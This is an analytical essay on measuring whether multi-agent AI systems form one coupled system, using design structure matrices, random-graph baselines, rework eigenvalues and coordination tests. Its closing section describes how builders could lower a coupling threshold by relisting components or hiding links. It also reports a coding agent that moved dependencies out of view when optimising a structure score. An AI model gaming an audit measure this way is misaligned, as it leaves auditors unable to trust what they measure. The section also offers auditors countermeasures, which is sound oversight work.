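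*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes a different kind of measure, one that separates redundancy, information that several agents share, from synergy, information available only from the agents in combination. The paper describes experiments by Christoph Riedl in which groups without special instructions had strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Neither redundancy nor synergy alone predicted whether a group succeeded, and performance improved only when both were present.

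## Which thresholds could indicate one coupled system

None of the measures discussed so far has a natural value at which separate parts become one system. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin could call one design more modular than another of similar size, but not modular in an absolute sense. Baldwin and colleagues set cut-offs for the size of the Core, but based them on their own sample of software. Anyone who wants a cut-off for AI systems therefore has to decide first what it should detect.

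### Three meanings of "one system"

The planner and the flight agent in the holiday service could count as one system because nobody can redesign one without redesigning the other, because they fail together, or because they pursue the same goal. One of these can be true without the others. Two agents that run on the same model may fail on the same tasks even though a programmer can rewrite either alone. A buying agent and a selling agent influence each other with every offer but have opposing goals.

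| Meaning | Measures that bear on it | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can't redesign the parts separately | Cyclic groups and propagation cost in the design matrix | Replace one part and see whether the others still work |
| The parts fail together | The run-time matrix with measured transmission rates, and lists of shared components | Plant an error and see how far it spreads, and count failures on the same tasks |
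| The parts pursue one goal | None directly | Disturb one part and see whether the others adjust to reach the same result |

Shared goals matter because of a long-standing debate about very capable AI. Studies of superintelligence have typically imagined one rational agent with a utility function, which ranks every possible outcome. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, instead pictures developers automating one task after another until AI services cover almost everything, including the development of new services. Agents are one class of product among these services. Drexler argues that such a collection is not equivalent to a single utility-maximising agent, and that even a system made entirely of rational agents need not maximise a utility function.

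Suppose three agents vote on where a family should go. The first prefers Rome to Oslo and Oslo to Cairo, the second prefers Oslo to Cairo and Cairo to Rome, and the third prefers Cairo to Rome and Rome to Oslo. The group prefers Rome to Oslo, Oslo to Cairo and Cairo to Rome, each by two votes to one. No set of scores for the cities can produce this cycle, so the group has no utility function, although each agent has one and every vote affects the result.

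If Drexler is right, a tightly coupled network of services could lack the single overriding goal that makes a superintelligent agent seem dangerous. But he says that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study, so it would be useful to know whether a design structure matrix could detect such behaviour.

### Whether the wiring can reveal a shared goal

A system can be tightly coupled without having a goal. Almost half the files in Berkeley DB, an ordinary database, depend on one another, but nobody thinks the database has a goal.

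Agents can also coordinate with very few connections between them. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of ten agents in a guessing game. Each agent proposes a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to take different roles.

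Some groups of agents received only the rules. In a second set of groups, each agent also had a persona, which made the agents consistently different from one another. A third set had personas and advice to think about what the other agents might do. Only the agents in the third set also made contributions that complemented one another in a way that served the goal.

A matrix can't distinguish these groups. Suppose an analyst includes the program that announces the result. Every guess influences the announcement, which influences all ten agents, so the 11 components form one cyclic group with a propagation cost of 100%, whichever instructions the agents received. The advice is one sentence in a prompt and doesn't change the links, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* describes it as a control that moves the group from chaotic behaviour to stable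 coordination.

Examining the connections between components is still useful, because agents can adjust to one another only if information passes between them or reaches them from a common source. In Riedl's game, the common sources were the shared instructions and the announcements. A matrix that includes such components shows where coordination could come from and which component an engineer could remove to stop it. If a complete matrix shows no path between two agents and no component in common, they can't be adjusting to each other. They may still have the same goal, just as two thermostats in different houses may both be set to 20 degrees.

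Riedl looked for coordination in the agents' behaviour instead. One of the tests compares how well the group's current error predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses predict it:

```
score = I(group error now; group error next)
        − sum over all agents of I(agent's guess now; group error next)
```

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A positive score means the group as a whole reveals more about its next state than the separate predictions added together.

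A threshold of zero could miss coordinated groups. Riedl notes that the score can be negative even when agents are coordinating, because it counts repeated information many times. Suppose ten agents always make the same choice between high and low, and repeat it in the next round. The group's state gives one bit of information about its next state, but so does each agent's choice, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. Ten agents choosing at random would score 0, so by this test they would look more like a group than the ten that always agree.

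Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled versions of the same data. One shuffle breaks the connection between guesses and the agents that made them. Another shifts the agents' records in time, which preserves each agent's own pattern but disrupts the alignment between agents. This is a sound way to detect coordination, but it can't establish where a goal came from, and in this game the instructions gave all the agents the same goal.

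### The 5% rule in a system of 17 components

The wiring has more bearing on whether parts need joint redesign or fail together. The most obvious candidate threshold is the 5% rule for the Core, which Baldwin and colleagues devised for systems with more than 300 components. The median program in Wang and colleagues' sample of 60 agent programs had 17 components, and 5% of 17 is less than one.

In a system of 17 components, two that depend on each other make up 12% of the total, so one agent and one tool that returns results are enough to make the system core-periphery. Two separate pairs make it multi-core, because neither is 1.5 times as large as the other. Many programs for finding cyclic groups also report every lone component as a group of one. With such a program, a 17-component system without any cycles would have 17 equal groups, each with 5.9% of the components, and the rule would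 classify it as multi-core too.

Rescaling the percentages wouldn't solve the problem, because concern about a Core depends partly on its absolute size. Baldwin and colleagues suggest that developers can still understand a relatively large Core in a small program, since they can inspect its dependencies directly. A Core of eight agents would be 47% of a system with 17 components, but an engineer could draw it on one page. Eight agents may well be harder to understand than eight source files, since each agent can respond to a message in many different ways, and the percentage doesn't reflect that difficulty either.

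### How large a Core chance would produce

A more useful comparison is with a system of the same size whose links are random. Newman, Strogatz and Watts (2001), in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*, developed a theory of networks that are random in every respect except how many links each node has. Newman (2002), in *Random graphs as models of networks*, explains how it applies to directed links. As links are added to a large random network, a giant cyclic group appears, meaning one that contains a sizeable share of all nodes however large the network is. It appears when this sum reaches zero:

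```
sum over all components of (2jk − j − k)
```

Here j is the number of components that directly depend on a given component, and k is the number it directly depends on. If j and k are independent with the same average z, the average of 2jk is 2z², and the condition becomes 2z² − 2z = 0. The giant group therefore appears when components average more than one dependency each.

The group's size follows from a short calculation. Let v be the chance that a randomly chosen dependency leads to a dead end, a place from which only a few components can be reached. For that to happen, all further dependencies of the component at its end must lead to dead ends as well. If links fall at random, the number of dependencies per component follows a Poisson distribution, and this gives an equation for v:

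```
v = e^(−z(1 − v))

share of components in the giant cyclic group = (1 − v)²

z = 28 / 17 = 1.65:   v = 0.33,   (1 − v)² = 0.44
```

The probability is squared because a member of the group needs at least one dependency leading into the well-connected part of the network and at least one coming from it. Each has a probability of 1 − v, or about two-thirds.

Wang and colleagues report medians of 28 links and 17 components for their sample. In a large random network with the same ratio of links to components, about 44% of the components would be in one cyclic group. The propagation cost would also be about 44%, because two-thirds of the components could reach that group and two-thirds could be reached from it. A Core of 40% in an AI system is therefore not by itself a sign of unusual coupling.

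The calculation assumes a very large network, in which short cycles outside the giant group are rare enough to ignore. Such cycles are common in a system of 17 components. If 28 links fall at random among the 272 off-diagonal cells, the expected number of pairs that depend on each other is 1.4, and the expected number of three-component cycles is 1.3. The chance of at least one mutual pair is 79%. Under the 5% rule, at least 79% of random systems of this size would therefore count as having a large cyclic group, which makes the rule almost useless for detection.

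The ratio of 28 to 17 is also uncertain because it depends on which links are counted and which tool extracts them. Of the 2,834 links Wang and colleagues count in the sample, 973 are undirected bindings, such as the link between an agent and its prompt. If the median program has the same mix, leaving out the bindings reduces its links from 28 to about 18, z to 1.08, and the expected giant group from 44% to 2%. On the same sample, Agentic Radar's medians give a ratio of 0.8, below the point at which a giant group appears.

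Links in AI systems aren't independent, either. A call usually returns a result, so many links come in pairs. If the 28 links were 14 two-way pairs placed at random, components would belong to the same cyclic group whenever a path joined them. The expected share of components in the largest group would be 1 − v, or 67%, because a component would no longer need separate routes in and out.

The average number of links can be misleading even when it is accurate. The design matrix of the report-writing system has nine dependencies among seven components, an average of 1.29 per component. But the components that others rely on mostly depend on nothing themselves, so the full sum is −6, which is consistent with the matrix having no cycles. For the run-time matrix, the sum is +42. Newman wrote that researchers had rarely measured incoming and outgoing links together, which left the theory for directed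 networks largely untested, but an analyst with a complete matrix can count both.

For a small system, random simulation is safer than the formula. A computer can generate thousands of random matrices with the same number of components, the same number of incoming and outgoing links for each component, and the same number of two-way pairs. The analyst can then report the share of these matrices whose Core is at least as large as the real system's. A low share means that the system is more cyclic than most random systems with the same link counts, but it doesn't show that the cycles cause trouble.

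### Rework that never dies out

Some thresholds come from what happens over time instead of from a count. Smith and Eppinger (1995), in *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration*, replace the marks in a DSM with estimates of rework. In their work transformation matrix, an entry of 0.3 in row A, column B means that completely redesigning B forces engineers to redo 30% of the work on A. That rework creates further rework elsewhere:

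```
work in the next round = matrix × work in this round
```

If the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1, the rework shrinks from round to round and the design settles. At 1 or above, the rework never stops. Engineers can often check this without calculating eigenvalues, because the largest must be below 1 if every row, or every column, sums to less than 1.

In one of Smith and Eppinger's examples, designing a camera involves four interdependent tasks. The largest eigenvalue is 0.674, so the design settles, but only after engineers have done the equivalent of 2.4 to 3.8 complete designs for each task. Smith and Eppinger also applied the method to brakes at General Motors, where 28 of more than 100 design parameters formed an interdependent block. The largest eigenvalue belonged to a group of parameters that determined the stopping distance, such as pedal force, whereas the engineers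 had thought that noise, pulsation and wear controlled how often they had to repeat the work.

An AI team could estimate rework in the same way. Suppose a researcher agent works closely with a checker, and a writer works closely with an editor. The numbers below are invented:

| | Researcher | Checker | Writer | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Researcher** | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Checker** | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
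| **Writer** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Editor** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.7, which is also the largest eigenvalue. Because this is below 1, any redesign eventually settles. If a programmer completely redesigns the researcher and the checker, the writer needs 10% of its design work redone in the next round, then 12%, then 11%, and so on. The total is 67% for both the writer and the editor. It is much larger than the direct link of 10% because each round of rework creates more within the pair.

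If the entries of 0.6 were 0.9, the largest eigenvalue would be 1. Rework within either pair alone would still die out, with an eigenvalue of 0.9, but together the pairs would keep creating rework for each other indefinitely. The weak links between the pairs would then determine whether anyone can finish the design, which is a good reason to treat the pairs as one system.

An eigenvalue of 1 isn't a general test of whether parts form one system. Two pairs of agents with no links between the pairs would also have an eigenvalue of 1 if the entries within each pair were 1. A chain of agents without cycles has an eigenvalue of 0, however much each redesign disrupts the next agent. The threshold separates designs that settle from designs that don't, and engineers may need to redesign several parts together in either case.

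The estimates are another weak point. General Motors' engineers described dependencies as strong, medium or weak, and Smith and Eppinger entered these as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05. They point out that multiplying every entry by the same factor leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so the method would still identify the same tasks as the most troublesome, which is mainly what managers want to know, according to the DSM community's page *Advanced numerical DSM techniques*. But the eigenvalues would change. If the true values in the camera example were all 50% higher than the estimates, the largest eigenvalue would be 1.01 instead of 0.674, and the design would never settle.

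The method also assumes that engineers work on all the tasks in every round, that rework is proportional to the work that caused it, and that the proportions stay constant. Smith and Eppinger admit that the last two assumptions are mathematically convenient but harder to support with evidence. A programmer who rewrites one agent's prompt at a time wouldn't satisfy the first.

### Weak links and the length of a run

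Simon's building with insulated rooms suggests a different threshold, based on the strength of links between groups relative to links within them. Ando and Simon (1961) expressed this idea mathematically in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* and showed that a nearly decomposable system behaves like a set of independent groups in the short run and like a simpler system, with one variable per group, in the long run.

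Suppose the same four agents each estimate how many hours a report will take, and revise their estimates in rounds. Each new estimate gives a weight of 50% to the agent's own last estimate, 40% to its close partner's, and 10% to that of one agent in the other pair. The researcher listens to the writer, the checker listens to the editor, and the reverse is also true:

| Round | Researcher | Checker | Writer | Editor |
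|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 | 78 | 70 | 30 | 22 |
| 3 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 34.8 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| 20 | 50.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 49.7 |

After three rounds, the members of each pair almost agree, but the two pairs' estimates still differ by about 31 hours. After 20 rounds, all four agents have nearly the same estimate. An observer would see two systems in a short run and one in a long run, although the links never change.

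The usual measure of links between groups is the maximum degree of coupling, ε. *Boosting Item-based Collaborative Filtering via Nearly Uncoupled Random Walks* (2019), a paper on recommender systems, defines it by splitting a matrix whose rows each add up to 1 into separate blocks and a remainder multiplied by ε. When the remainder is scaled in the usual way, ε is the largest share of any row that lies outside that row's own group, which is 0.1 in this example. For two groups linked this way, the gap between their averages is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, or 0.8, in every round.

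A threshold for ε therefore depends on how long the agents run and how much influence the analyst will ignore. If two groups count as separate when less than 10% of the gap between them closes, ε must be below about 1% for a run of five rounds and below about 0.1% for a run of fifty. Fisher and Ando (1962) note in a footnote in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* that for any standard of approximation, some level of coupling is weak enough to meet it, and that a stricter standard requires weaker links. The theorems thus guarantee that a threshold exists for each purpose, but they don't supply a single threshold for all of them.

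Even then, the error from treating the groups separately doesn't depend on ε alone. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, found that it also depends on properties of the groups, including how strongly the parts within each group are coupled. The theorems also mostly concern linear systems. Fisher and Ando mention an extension to one important class of nonlinear systems, but agents that exchange text may not belong to it.

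The ratio of strengths between pairs to strengths within them can rise even when redesigning one pair creates less work in the other. In the rework matrix, the entries between pairs are one-sixth as strong as those within them. If the entries within pairs fell from 0.6 to 0.2, the ratio would rise to one-half, and the two pairs would look more coupled. But redesigning one pair would then create only 16% of a redesign for each agent in the other, down from 67%, because less rework would circulate inside each pair. Anyone who wants to know how much work a redesign would create should calculate that total instead of relying on the ratio.

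### How to earn a threshold

A threshold would be more convincing if it predicted something that engineers could observe. Nobody seems to have established one for AI systems in this way, but the procedure isn't complicated:

1. Choose one outcome. For joint redesign, it might be whether replacing an agent lowers the system's success rate until someone adjusts the other agents. For shared failure, it might be whether an error planted in one component reaches more than half the others.
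2. Collect many systems built by different teams, and fix the rules for listing components and dependencies before testing anything.
3. Calculate the measure for each system and test the outcome separately.
4. Choose the threshold using half of the systems, and apply it unchanged to the rest.
5. Repeat the calculation with randomly rewired matrices that have the same numbers of components, links and two-way pairs.
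6. Report how often the threshold raises a false alarm and how often it misses a coupled system.

The outcome test needs enough tasks to distinguish a real effect from chance. If a system succeeds on 80% of 100 tasks before the replacement and 70% of another 100 tasks afterwards, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the 10-point fall could easily be chance. With 400 tasks each time, the standard error is about 3 points, and the same fall would be clear evidence of a real effect.

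Suppose a team then tests 200 systems against the rule that a Core with at least half the components indicates one coupled system. These results are hypothetical:

| | Replacement disrupted other agents | Replacement caused no disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Core of half or more | 60 | 48 |
| Smaller Core | 20 | 72 |

The rule misses 20 of 80 coupled systems (25%) and raises a false alarm for 48 of 120 separable ones (40%). When it indicates coupling, it is right 56% of the time. With the same error rates, that figure falls to 17% if only a tenth of the systems an auditor examines are coupled. A published threshold should therefore come with both error rates and a description of the systems used to set it.

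Randomly rewiring the matrices tests whether the arrangement of the links helps predict the outcome. If the rewired matrices predict it almost as well, the threshold mainly reflects the number of components and links, and counting them would be enough. This is a real possibility, since Zhao found no advantage for the real dependencies in six collections of agent runs. A stronger experiment would rewire the systems themselves, connecting the same agents in several ways with the same number of links and testing the outcome for each version.

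To be 95% confident that a threshold misses fewer than 5% of coupled systems, such a study would need to test it on at least 59 of them without a single miss. Sixty programs copied from the same template wouldn't be enough, because the threshold would probably detect all of them or miss all of them.

Coordination towards a goal needs its own outcome measure. In Riedl's game, an experimenter could hold one agent's guess fixed and check whether the others compensate. Compensation wouldn't prove that the agents share a goal, because heaters with separate thermostats in the same room also produce more heat when one of them breaks.

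### Lowering the number without reducing the coupling

A threshold gives builders a reason to stay below it, particularly if customers or regulators treat a coupled system less favourably. The easiest way is to change the list of components. A Core of eight agents makes up 47% of a system of 17 components. If the builder lists 184 more items separately, such as prompts, settings and rarely used tools, the Core falls below 4% and the system is classified as hierarchical. The builder can also merge the eight agents into a single "writing service", which hides their dependencies on one another in one diagonal cell and leaves a system with ten components and no Core.

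A builder can also move a connection somewhere the analyst won't look. Two agents that share a listed memory store could instead exchange notes through an online document, which appears in the code only as an ordinary web page. Agents can also choose their partners during a run, so that the partners aren't identified in the source code. Or the builder could remove a link but write prompts that require both agents to use the same format for notes. The agents would then still have to be redesigned together, as Parnas's modules did when they all relied on one storage format.

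Weighted measures are easier to adjust because somebody has to estimate the weights. A team can lower a rework eigenvalue from 1.2 to 0.96 by reducing every estimate by a fifth, and an outsider would struggle to show that the new estimates are wrong.

When Sagenschneider gave a coding agent a formula for the cost of bad structure, the agent's code relied more on classes that the framework runs without a visible call. An AI developer that optimises its own design for a low propagation cost might move dependencies out of view in the same way, without intending to deceive, because such designs score well.

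An auditor can make these changes harder by fixing the list of component types in advance, comparing the source code with logs of real runs, and asking for the number of components reached as well as the share. Outcome tests offer better protection, because an error planted in one agent will still reach the other through the online document, and replacing an agent will still disrupt a partner that depends on its notes being in a certain format. However, builders could train agents to recognise a familiar planted error, so auditors would have to keep the errors secret and keep changing them.
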